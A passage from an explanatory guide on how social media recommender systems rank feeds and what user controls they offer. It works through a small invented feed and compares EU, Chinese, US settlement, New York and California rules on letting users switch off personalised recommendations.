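# Customisable social media feeds and the option to switch off recommendations: how to design, build and test them

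## How a social media feed is ranked and where a user can intervene

A social media feed is the stream of posts or videos that an app shows a user. The platform's recommender system is the software that selects and orders these items. On most large platforms, it predicts engagement, meaning measured reactions such as likes, comments, shares and viewing time, and puts the items with the strongest predicted reactions near the top. A user who never opens the settings sees this ranking by default.

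Customisable feeds let the user change part of the ranking process. An off switch replaces the default feed with one without personalised recommendations. A topic control lets the user ask for more, less or none of a subject, and some newer controls accept requests in ordinary language. A custom feed goes further by using rules set by the user or a third party. These options differ a lot in what they can change and how hard they are to build, mostly because they act at different stages of ranking.

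### Followed and recommended content

Most feeds combine followed content, which comes from accounts, pages or groups the user has chosen to follow, with recommended content, which the recommender system inserts from accounts the user does not follow. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls these "connected" and "unconnected" content and publishes their proportions for Facebook's Feed in the United States. In Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), followed content made up 49.6% of views between April and June 2026, excluding ads, and recommendations made up 36.6%. The rest came from minor products such as Events and from logging discrepancies. The recommended share does not rise every quarter (it was 39.0% in the previous one). But the share of views going to friends' posts has fallen a lot over a longer period, from 57% for friends and family in Meta's *Introducing the Widely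 Viewed Content Report* (2021) to 20.2% for friends in the spring of 2026. Meta may have defined the category slightly differently in 2021, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

### The stages of ranking

A platform cannot run its best prediction model on every post each time somebody opens the app, so engineers build the recommender system as a funnel. Methods that need little computation first narrow the pool of posts, and methods that need more are used on those that remain. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes this design at Instagram, which had more than 1,000 machine learning models in production because it ranks many things besides the main feed (Stories, comments, notifications) and its engineers experiment constantly at every layer of each funnel.

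The funnel starts by fetching candidates, the items that might appear in the feed. For followed content, the system just looks up recent posts from the accounts the user follows. Recommended content requires a search through everything else, often with a pair of neural networks, as Meta (2023) describes for Explore, Instagram's page of recommended photos and videos. One network turns the user into a list of numbers and the other does the same for each item. Training brings the two lists close together when the user is likely to engage with the item. The platform can compute the item lists in advance, so when the user opens the app, it only has to find the items whose lists are closest to the user's. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, Explore now fetches up to 1,500 items with this and related methods, and a light model passes the best 100 to a heavier one.

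The system also removes ineligible items. Before scoring, filters on X, formerly Twitter, drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts containing muted words, according to the documentation that X released with its code in May 2026. A second check after scoring removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. This check is stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis of the code X released in August 2026, counts 26 checks that don't apply when the user follows the author. This is sensible enough, because wrongly hiding a stranger's post as spam does less harm than hiding something the user asked for.

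Next, a model estimates how likely this particular user is to react in each possible way to each remaining candidate. Facebook uses over 100 prediction models for its Feed, according to Meta's public guide to ranking, including ones for how likely the user is to comment, share, watch a video, hide the post, or call it "worth your time" in a survey. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, according to JOPR, and some concern unwelcome reactions such as muting the author. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on building feeds from users' stated intentions, notes that even Reddit, once known for a relatively simple "Hot" feed, eventually adopted engagement-based personalisation.

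The system next combines the predictions into one number, usually by a weighted sum:

score = c₁ × p₁ + c₂ × p₂ + c₃ × p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each c is a coefficient for how much the platform values that reaction. Unwelcome reactions get negative coefficients. In the version Instagram's engineers published for Explore, predicted clicks and likes add to the score and a predicted "see less" subtracts from it.

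The sum depends on the probabilities being accurate. If a model predicts twice the true chance of a comment, the feed changes as if the coefficient for comments had been doubled. Meta explains that Instagram's engineers check for such errors by dividing the predicted rate of a reaction by the observed rate. A perfect predictor gives 1.

The final adjustments are mostly for variety. Explore may apply a rule against showing the same author twice in a row. According to JOPR, X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and the third by about 0.44, with the multiplier continuing to fall to a minimum of 0.25. It also multiplies the score of every recommended post by 0.75, and applies the same discount to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. Some posts are hard to classify as followed or recommended content, because someone who follows an account has asked to see what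 its owner writes, but has less clearly asked to see what its owner passes along.

Facebook mixes in recommended posts late, after scoring the content a user follows. These recommendations come from a separate system, which Meta describes in *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. Ads go in last. At that stage, X can still reorder ordinary posts so that ads appear next to compatible material.

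### Six posts and a score

An invented feed makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that six candidates have survived the filters for one user, and that the platform looks at only two reactions and counts a comment four times as heavily as a like:

score = p(like) + 4 × p(comment)

| Post | Content | Source | Age | p(like) | p(comment) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Friend's photo | Followed | 1 hour | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
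| B | Politics from a news page | Followed | 2 hours | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| C | Fitness video | Recommended | 10 hours | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| D | Political quarrel | Recommended | 5 hours | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| E | Cooking video | Recommended | 20 hours | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| F | Gardening club notice | Followed | 6 hours | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The default order is D, C, B, A, E, F. The quarrel comes first because the 15% chance of a comment supplies 0.60 of its 0.70 points, even though the user is half as likely to like it as the friend's photo. Setting the coefficient for comments to zero changes the order to C, E, A, D, F, B, with the same predictions.

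So the coefficients matter a great deal, and the company chooses them. Meta's engineers say they tune such coefficients on Explore by choosing a goal and setting limits on how far other measures may fall. Software then searches for the best settings in live use, sometimes for more than a month. A user's opinion of the feed affects that search only if somebody has made it one of the measures.

X published its working coefficients on 13 August 2026, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), a Russian news article whose title means "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like". By JOPR's reading, a like then had a coefficient of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. The values change often. By early December, according to Mick's thread on the latest release, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a like stood at 0.708 and "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August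 to −55.72. Only the ratios matter, though. Between the two readings, the "not interested" coefficient went from about 86 times the size of a like's to about 79 times, even though it grew in absolute terms.

The coefficient for reports multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post, and for most posts that chance is tiny. JOPR rightly calls it a myth that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure people got by dividing 234 by 0.5. Rare reactions have large coefficients mostly so that they affect the score at all. With the December values, a one-in-a-thousand chance of "not interested" takes about 0.056 off the score, roughly what an 8% chance of a like adds.

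### Where each control acts

The same six posts illustrate how much each kind of control can affect a feed. A filter is a rule that removes matching items. A user-set weight is a number that raises or lowers the score of matching items without removing them.

| Control | Stage where it acts | Example | Resulting feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Fetching and scoring | Followed content only, newest first | A, B, F |
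| Filter | Removal of ineligible items | No politics | C, A, E, F |
| Weight | Scoring | Halve the score of political posts | C, A, D, E, B, F |
| Added topic | Fetching | More gardening | F and newly fetched gardening posts compete with the rest |
| Replacement ranking | Scoring, sometimes fetching too | Count predicted likes only | C, E, A, D, F, B |

The off switch acts at the earliest stage of any of the controls. It stops the system from fetching C, D and E, and it discards the predicted reactions. Facebook's Following view is an example. It shows posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order, with no recommended content, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. A non-profiled feed is one that the platform selects and orders without profiling the user (roughly, without automated use of personal data to infer interests or behaviour). It doesn't have to show the newest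 posts first.

Filters and weights both depend on the system identifying a post's topic correctly. If it wrongly labels the gardening notice as politics, a filter removes the notice and the user will probably never know, whereas a weight only lowers its score. But the weight also leaves the quarrel in third place, and a user who has just asked for less politics might reasonably think the control is broken.

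Multiplying scores can reduce a topic but doesn't work well for adding one. Doubling F's score gives 0.24, which leaves it last, and tripling it gives 0.36, which lifts it one place. No multiplier can produce a second gardening post, because the system fetched only one. A request to add a topic therefore has to reach the fetching stage. X's released code includes a separate source of candidates for topics and a step that looks up the topics a user follows.

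Even then, the new posts may not reach the feed. On Explore in 2023, Instagram's engineers trained the light model to pick the items that the heavy model would rank highest. The light model would therefore tend to drop a post that a user has asked for but is not expected to engage with, before a weight applied to the final score could raise its rank. Anyone building a "more of this" control needs to check every stage that removes posts.

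A replacement ranking can take over the scoring alone or the fetching as well. If it only reorders the platform's candidates, it cannot show posts the platform did not fetch. Platforms can also adjust the order after scoring. The likes-only order in the table begins with two videos, C and E, and Facebook's rule of thumb against several videos in a row would move one of them down. X's 0.75 discount on recommended posts would change the default order to D, B, A, C, E, F. The designer of a control has to decide whether such adjustments still apply once a user has chosen an order.

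### Why behaviour outweighs stated wishes

A stated preference is what a user says they want, as opposed to what their behaviour suggests. Recommender systems learn mostly from behaviour, and the most obvious reason is that there is far more data on it. *KuaiLive-M3* (2026), a research dataset from live streaming, contains 35.8 million records of what people played and 25,403 questionnaire answers, or about 1,400 records for each answer. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), which examined about 7,600 users of a video service, 60% had reported at most one in 1,000 videos they saw, and over 95% had reported at most one in 100. Reporting took several taps, and many users may have just skipped what they disliked.

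In October 2022, Facebook introduced two buttons, Show more and Show less. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) explained that pressing one temporarily raised or lowered the ranking score of a post and others like it. In a technical account published the same day, Meta (2022) put the number of button presses "a few orders of magnitude" below the number of ordinary interactions, such as likes and comments. The presses were also ambiguous. Someone who chose Show less on a cousin's post about a car might have wanted fewer posts about cars or fewer posts from the cousin.

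Because button presses were scarce, the engineers first trained a model on more plentiful data, such as likes and shares, to produce a list of numbers for each user and each post. They then used the button presses to adjust those lists. This lets the system apply what it learned from likes when estimating what users say they want. Meta says little about a drawback of this method, which is that the system identifies posts similar to a rejected one partly through patterns it learned from likes, and those patterns may not match what the user had in mind.

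The second step was deciding what to count as a negative example. A model that predicts likes treats a like as a yes and the absence of a like as a no. Hardly anyone presses Show more or Show less, so a model trained that way would have predicted almost no presses for many users, and its predictions would not have moved any posts. Facebook instead used only the presses, counting Show more as a yes and Show less as a no. The model then estimated which button a user would be more likely to choose if they rated a given post. It could do this even for people who had never pressed either button, so their feeds changed too.

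By March 2025, Meta had renamed the buttons Interested and Not interested (its June 2026 description of the Feed still uses the old names), and its more recent work relies on surveys. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes a model that goes beyond likes and watch time by learning from people's answers to questions about their true interest in the short videos they see. Such feedback is still scarce. Meta (2026) calls the survey answers "extremely sparse" and fills the gaps by feeding in the predictions it already makes about behaviour. In the *KuaiLive-M3* experiments, adding questionnaire data improved several ranking models, which suggests that even sparse answers are useful. However, one method designed around such data failed to beat the best model that used behaviour alone, apparently because it had too few answers to learn from.

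This scarcity matters because what users do can differ from what they want. Facebook's engineers had already noticed people who liked a post and then asked for less of the same, perhaps because they had seen enough. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a broader mismatch. It reports on a study by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared each user's algorithmic feed with the feed of accounts the user followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. Holding a value such as humility or hedonism isn't the same as asking for a particular feed, so the study doesn't show whether these users wanted the clashing posts removed. But it does weaken the assumption that people want more of whatever they react to. Post D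 in the invented feed illustrates the problem, since a user who replies to political quarrels out of irritation gives the ranking system strong evidence for showing more of them.

Many users have worked out that the feed tracks what they do, and they try to steer it through their behaviour. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) identified six kinds of explicit feedback among its participants, of which marking a post "Not interested" was the most common. It also identified nine kinds of ordinary behaviour that people used deliberately as a signal. This seems a poor form of control when it leads people to avoid posts they would enjoy. *PILOT* (2025), a paper on tools for writing one's own feed, notes that some users do this because they fear what the feed will do next.

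### From hide buttons to written requests

Early controls let users hide a post or unfollow an account. In 2015 Facebook also let them pick friends and Pages whose new posts would appear at the top, because, as Frantz wrote in *Updated Controls for News Feed*, "you're the only one who truly knows what is most meaningful to you". Facebook added Show more and Show less seven years later. The ranking formula Twitter published in 2023 gave predicted negative feedback a high coefficient. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* therefore advised users to spend some time marking what they didn't want, but added that more explicit controls would be far better. The controls of 2025 and 2026 are more explicit. Instagram and TikTok let users name topics, and research systems such as *Bonsai* start from a request in the user's own words. A button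 press applies to one post, and the system has to guess the reason for it. A named topic covers every post on the subject, and a written request can add exceptions, so a user who gives instructions only once a month has a better chance of outweighing a month of clicks.

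## What regulators require platforms to offer

Laws on feed controls mostly concern the option to switch off recommendations. Several jurisdictions require platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on personal data, and some specify in detail how users must be able to reach it. Almost no laws require topic controls, and none of the main ones entitles users to describe the feed they want in their own words.

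The rules also differ on which feed is the default. In the EU and China, users have to opt in to the non-personalised feed. A US court judgment gives teenagers on Instagram and Facebook a similar choice, while New York and California have passed laws that would make a non-personalised feed the default for children.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's main law on online platforms is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022). Articles 25 and 27 apply to online platforms, meaning services that store what users post and make it public. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or balance-sheet total are exempt. Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission, the EU's executive. These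 include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. A medium-sized forum that ranks its posts therefore has to explain the ranking but doesn't have to offer an alternative.

Article 27 requires a platform to describe the "main parameters" of its recommender system in its terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for changing them. The description must cover the criteria that matter most in selecting what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. For the invented feed of six posts, a reasonable description would tell users that the platform orders posts by predicted likes and comments, and that it gives comments more weight to encourage conversation. The phrase "main parameters" probably doesn't require the platform to reveal that a comment counts exactly four times as much as a like, although X publishes figures of that kind.

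The same article requires platforms with several options for ordering content to let users choose one and change their choice at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ranking appears. A switch buried in the account settings fits that wording poorly, though the act sets no maximum number of taps. The requirement does not apply to platforms with only one ranking.

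Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large platforms to offer "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that doesn't rely on profiling. The act uses the definition of profiling in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, under which a system is profiling only if it evaluates something about the person.

The DSA's requirement to offer a non-profiled option applies to "each" recommender system, which could create a lot of work for platforms. The act defines a recommender system broadly enough to include almost any automated system that suggests or orders information, including search results. On a strict reading, Instagram's Stories and comments each need their own non-profiled version, as the main feed does. But the act doesn't explain how to count recommender systems when dozens of models contribute to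 one screen.

In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, to remove its obligation to offer an option not based on profiling. The court dismissed the case in November 2025.

Article 38 does not specify what the alternative should contain, so it could show recent posts from followed accounts, the most popular posts in the country, or something else. Vicinanza's *User Autonomy and Algorithmic Recommendations under the Digital Services Act* describes the provision as a right to access an option, which is accurate because the personalised feed can remain the default.

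Even the simplest version raises a question about profiling, because a list of followed accounts is personal data that reveals a lot about someone's interests. Looking up the list probably isn't profiling, since the system carries out an instruction and evaluates nothing. This is much less clear if the platform uses the list to guess what else the user would like. The same seems true of a saved request for more gardening posts, because the user has stated the interest and the system doesn't have to infer it.

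Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It mentions some practices on which the Commission may issue guidance, including giving one choice more prominence and repeatedly asking for a choice that the user has already made. A large coloured button for keeping the personalised feed next to small grey text for leaving it would clearly risk breaching the prohibition. But the prohibition doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer law or the GDPR covers, and it isn't always clear which law governs a screen that asks about both personal data and the feed. Campaigners have tested these articles in the Dutch group Bits of Freedom's case against Meta and in EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which concerns YouTube.

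| Article | Who must comply | What a builder can check | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27(1)–(2) | Online platforms, except small companies | The terms give the most important ranking criteria, the reasons for their relative importance and every option for changing them | How much detail is enough |
| 27(3) | The same platforms, if they have several ranking options | The user can choose and change the option at any time from the screen where the ranking appears | How many taps are acceptable |
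| 38 | Designated very large platforms | Every recommender system has an option without profiling | What the option shows, and what counts as one system |
| 25 | Online platforms, except small companies | The screen presents the choices evenly, and the app doesn't keep asking after the user has chosen | Where persuasion becomes manipulation |

None of these articles requires a topic control. The nearest thing in EU policy is the Commission's recommendation, in its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, that platforms give more weight to what children explicitly ask for than to what is inferred from their behaviour.

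### The Commission's findings on addictive design

The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission has used this duty to challenge engagement-driven ranking directly, so a platform that offers a good off switch can still face action over its default feed.

On 10 July 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach over the design of Instagram and Facebook. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had not properly assessed how that design affects users' physical and mental wellbeing, and its existing safeguards didn't work well enough. The investigation covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "highly personalised recommender systems".

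Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real screen-time breaks and make the recommender system "less engagement-oriented". An engineer can easily check whether autoplay is off, but the last requirement is harder to check because it doesn't specify how much change would be enough. Meta could reduce the coefficient for comments or give more influence to survey answers, and either change would fit the description.

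Verfassungsblog calls the finding's legal basis contestable and argues that its strategic and symbolic side explains more. The legal doubt is reasonable because the DSA has no list of prohibited feed designs, so the Commission has to show that particular features create a serious risk and that Meta's response was inadequate. Meta objects that the findings "don't accurately take into account the significant steps we've taken to protect teens", according to a news report reposted in BHRRC's *European Commission issues preliminary finding* (2026).

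The finding carries no penalty by itself. The investigation began in May 2024, and Meta can now defend itself before any final decision, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine as EU finds Instagram breach* (2026). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission had not made a final decision on addictive design by early December 2026, although it had acted against Meta on other matters. On 30 November it made Meta's promises about reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions legally binding, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Three days later it issued a preliminary finding about scam advertisements, in its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

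TikTok faces similar findings. In February 2026 the Commission concluded that infinite scroll could put TikTok's users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the finding "categorically false and entirely meritless". In November the Commission made a further preliminary finding about the "rabbit hole effect" of the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

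The November case is more relevant to topic controls. According to *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* (Loupia, 2026), TikTok may keep recommending videos about weight loss after a user presses "Not interested" on one. If the Commission confirms its view, very large platforms may have to make sure that such buttons have a real effect, at least on subjects that can harm people. That would still be much less than a general right to choose topics.

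### China's off switch and user tags

China's rules are older than the DSA and go further in one respect, which is that they don't exempt small platforms. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, which took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to companies that use recommendation algorithms to provide online information services in mainland China.

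Article 17 requires a provider to offer either an option that doesn't target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. If a user switches it off, the provider must stop the recommendation service immediately, but the article doesn't specify what should replace it. A provider that chooses the first approach could show everyone the same popular videos. If the second is applied literally, an app built entirely on recommendations might have very little to show.

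The article also requires providers to let users choose or delete the tags about their personal characteristics that are used for recommendations. If an app has labelled someone "fitness" and "politics", that person must be able to delete "politics" and keep the rest of the personalised feed. Of the major rules on feeds, this one comes closest to requiring a topic control.

It fits modern recommender systems poorly, however. Instagram's Explore represents each user as a list of numbers, and no single number has to mean "politics", so deleting a readable tag might leave the list unchanged. The article also doesn't specify whether the provider must delete the viewing history from which it derived the tag. If the history stays, the system could create the same tag again the next day. Anyone testing compliance should therefore delete a tag and then watch the feed for a while, because the tag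 can disappear from the settings page without the recommendations changing.

The penalties for breaching Article 17 are small. Unless another law sets a different penalty, the authorities can warn the provider and order it to correct the problem. A provider that refuses, or commits a serious breach, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and may have to suspend updates to its service.

### The settlement between Meta and the US states

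The United States has no federal law requiring an off switch, but since August 2026 a court judgment has required one for Meta's teenage users. State attorneys general sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, the two sides filed their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the judgment the same day. Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability.

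The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). The list in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) omits Florida, New Mexico and Texas. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture*.

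Published totals for Meta's payments differ. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) totals the payment schedules at a guaranteed $12.19 billion and a maximum of $17.21 billion, mostly in instalments over ten years. According to Scientific American, Meta gives a total of about $18 billion, of which it will pay roughly $12.7 billion in any case and $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar restrictions and match the payment. Texas's money may explain part of the difference. The conditions for the extra payment cover time limits, night-time blocks and age checks. They don't include a chronological feed, so the deal gives the states no extra money for persuading Meta's rivals to offer one.

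PPC Land describes the terms on the feed in enough detail to check a product against them:

- **Contents and order.** The "Non-Personalized Feed" consists of posts from accounts that the teenager follows or has friended, in chronological order.
- **Permitted changes.** Meta can still control what appears where this is reasonably necessary for platform integrity, security or legal compliance. The agreement doesn't treat such moderation as personalisation.
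- **Access.** Teenagers must have a "reasonably accessible" option to make this their default home feed.
- **Prompts.** Meta must offer the switch clearly and conspicuously within 10 days of identifying a new teen account, and again every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off.
- **Presentation.** The prompt can't preselect or favour either answer, and it must be separate from other settings.
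- **Parents.** A parent who uses Meta's supervision tools can choose the feed for a teenager, who then needs the parent's approval to change back.
- **Deadline.** Meta has four months from 27 August 2026, which means until late December.

This is far more precise than the DSA. For the six invented posts, the result must be A, B, F. Elsewhere, the agreement defines "reasonably accessible" for settings such as turning off autoplay. A user must be able to see the setting within three gestures and without scrolling, and it must have a clear label. A builder would be wise to use the same test for the feed.

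Some gaps remain. If the gardening club in post F is a Facebook group, it is unclear whether its notices come from an "account" the teenager follows. The permitted changes also don't include a filter for political posts, although the states seem unlikely to object to one the teenager had chosen.

The DSA treats repeated requests for a choice as a possible form of manipulation, but in the US agreement the reminders are a safeguard because they give a teenager about four chances a year to leave the personalised feed. Whether a reminder helps or nags depends a lot on whom the answer benefits and how easily the user can stop it. Meta would probably need different prompts for the two markets.

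Instagram described its version at the start of December. Teenagers can choose a feed of followed accounts for Home, for the short videos in Reels, or for both, and can still open the algorithmic feed, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*. Including Reels goes further than the judgment, which PPC Land describes as referring only to the home feed. Bell (2026), in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*, reported for Engadget on 4 December that the option was available. Meta had met the deadline with about three weeks to spare, at least on Instagram.

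All of this depends on Meta knowing who is a teenager. Within a year, it must use age checks that meet accuracy targets. A commercially available method may misclassify up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, and up to 3% of those aged 13 to 15. For methods Meta develops itself, the first-year limits are 14% and 7%. Teenagers whom a compliant system misclassifies as adults would never see the prompt.

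### Is an option enough?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, thinks the settlement leaves the main problem in place. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) calls the non-algorithmic feed the deal's most significant means of reducing compulsive use, but notes that teenagers have to choose it. Meta can also continue to collect behavioural data and use it to keep people in the app. EPIC accepts that the new commitments are an improvement, but argues that many of them only require Meta to provide protections it already claims to offer.

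California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, puts more emphasis on enforcement and speed. Meta must make the changes "within months", and an independent auditor will have wide access to information and can take concerns directly to the states. This emphasis has some merit, because although a verdict might have led to a stricter order, the states could also have lost, and appeals could have taken years. But Bonta's summary gives much more space to time limits and notifications than to the feed, which is one item in a long list.

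Meta's case is mostly about its competitors. PPC Land quotes Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, as saying that "this framework will only work if all our peers join us", presumably because teenagers who reach a limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead. This is a fair point about time limits but a weaker reason to keep the personalised feed as the default, because teenagers who prefer that feed could switch back to it without leaving Instagram.

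EPIC seems to be right about the default, because anyone who ignores the prompts stays with the engagement-driven feed, and people tend to leave defaults alone. The prompts are still an improvement on an obscure setting, since most teenagers will at least see the choice.

EPIC's model law would let platforms personalise feeds by default using only the preferences that users have expressly given. Adults could opt in to ranking based on their behaviour, which now supplies nearly all the data used for personalisation. Topic controls would become central to the default feed, because platforms would have little else to work with. No jurisdiction discussed in this section has adopted this approach as a general rule.

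### New York and California

New York and California set stricter rules for minors than the settlement does. New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, prohibits platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without verifiable parental consent. California's SB 976, signed that September, contains much the same rule. Both laws therefore make a non-personalised feed the default for minors, which only a parent can change.

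Both laws define an addictive feed as one in which the platform recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts based on information associated with the user or the user's device. The most important exception covers posts from people the user has asked to follow. Neither law requires chronological order. A platform could show a child the posts that are most popular among all its users, because that ranking uses no information about the child. New York also bars platforms from giving minors a worse service because they lack the personalised feed.

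The exceptions don't clearly cover topic controls. They cover requests for particular posts or for posts by particular people, including requests to block them or change their priority. A saved request for "more gardening" is information that stays associated with the user. On the wording of the statutes, a platform that added such a control to a child's feed could turn it into an addictive feed, even though the child had asked for gardening posts. A search for gardening would be legally safer, provided the platform didn't store the search and use it later.

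New York's feed restrictions take effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules. Attorney General Letitia James published proposed rules in September 2025 and took comments until 1 December.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law in court almost immediately, arguing that it violated the companies' freedom of speech. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked the feed restrictions while it considered the case, but in September 2025 it largely ruled for the state. The judges held that NetChoice had not shown the restrictions to be unconstitutional in general. They also held that it couldn't bring a more specific challenge on its members' behalf, because whether a feed expresses a company's own views depends on how that feed works. They did block a separate rule about hiding like counts.

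The ruling left individual companies free to sue over their own feeds. Meta did so that November, asking a federal court in California for a declaration and an injunction against Bonta (Meta, 2025). How a company builds its feed could affect its legal position, because a platform that ranks posts purely by predicted engagement may find it harder to argue that the ranking expresses its own views than one that applies editorial judgments.

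Until 1 January 2027, California's feed restriction applies only if the platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From that date, it applies to everyone the platform has not reasonably determined to be an adult, which makes age checks important for users of all ages.

### The requirements compared

| Rule | Who is covered | Is "off" the default or an option? | What must replace the personalised feed | Are topic controls required? |
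|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU DSA, Article 38 | All users of designated very large platforms | Option | Any selection and order that doesn't use profiling | No |
| China, Article 17 | Users of algorithmic recommendation services in mainland China | Option | A version that doesn't target personal characteristics, or no algorithmic recommendations at all | Partly: users can choose or delete the tags that describe them |
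| Meta settlement | Instagram and Facebook users aged 13 to 17 in the participating states and territories | Option, with regular prompts; a parent can make it the default | Posts from followed or friended accounts, in chronological order | No |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s on platforms with addictive feeds, from 180 days after the final rules | Default, unless a parent consents | Any feed that doesn't use information about the user, apart from exceptions such as followed accounts | No, and a saved topic may not fit the exceptions |
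| California SB 976 | Known minors; from January 2027, anyone not reasonably determined to be an adult | Default, unless a parent consents | Much the same as in New York | No, and a saved topic may not fit the exceptions |

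## What to show when recommendations are switched off

When a user switches recommendations off, the platform has to show something else or leave the screen blank. The law mostly leaves that choice to the platform. The choice matters because people who find the replacement useless will turn recommendations back on, and a platform that wants them to do so has little reason to make the replacement good.

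The table applies each of the six main options to the six invented posts from earlier. The user in that example follows a friend (post A), a news page (B) and a gardening club (F).

| Replacement | Selection rule | Data it still uses | What this user sees | What a user who follows nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | Recent posts from followed accounts, in order of time | The list of followed accounts | A, B, F | Nothing |
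| Followed accounts, ranked without profiling | The same posts, ordered by a rule that ignores the user's behaviour | The list, plus totals such as likes from everybody | A, B and F, perhaps in another order | Nothing |
| Popular items | The most viewed or liked posts in a country or language | Country, language and everybody's combined reactions | Mostly strangers' posts, possibly including C, D or E | The same popular posts |
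| Search and subscriptions | Posts that match a typed term or come from a chosen channel | The term and the list of channels | Nothing until the user searches or opens the subscriptions page | Search results only |
| Empty home page | None | None | A search bar and a menu | A search bar and a menu |
| Removal of the surface | None, because the tab or shelf disappears | None | One tab fewer | One tab fewer |

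### Followed accounts

Showing followed accounts newest first is the easiest option to build and explain. In the example, it leaves only posts A, B and F, half the feed. The user no longer sees the political quarrel but also loses the fitness and cooking videos, the two posts they were most likely to like.

The next problem is frequent posters. Suppose the friend posts once a week, the gardening club twice a week and the news page 20 times a day. The user then gets 143 posts a week, of which 140 come from the news page. A ranked feed would usually hide this imbalance, but a chronological one gives more space to any account that posts more often, including a spammer the user followed by mistake.

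A platform can reduce how much frequent posters crowd a feed without profiling anyone. It can fold consecutive posts from one account into a single entry that the user can expand, or limit how many posts each account gets per day. Folding is probably the safer choice where a rule demands chronological order, as the settlement between Meta and the US states does, because it keeps every post available and in order.

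Ranking posts from followed accounts without profiling offers more freedom, but the order depends on the rule chosen. Suppose the news post (B) has 2,000 likes from a million followers, the friend's photo (A) has 30 likes from 150 friends, and the club's notice (F) has 5 likes from 100 members. Sorting by total likes gives B, A, F, and will nearly always put large accounts first. Sorting by likes per follower gives A, F, B, which seems closer to what most people want from a list of people they know. The platform can't use the like and comment probabilities from the original example here, because they are predictions about this particular user.

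Users can also choose the order themselves. Instagram lets people mark accounts as favourites and view those accounts separately, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. A feed that shows favourites first and everything else in chronological order follows the user's explicit instruction, so it probably involves no profiling.

### When there is nothing to show

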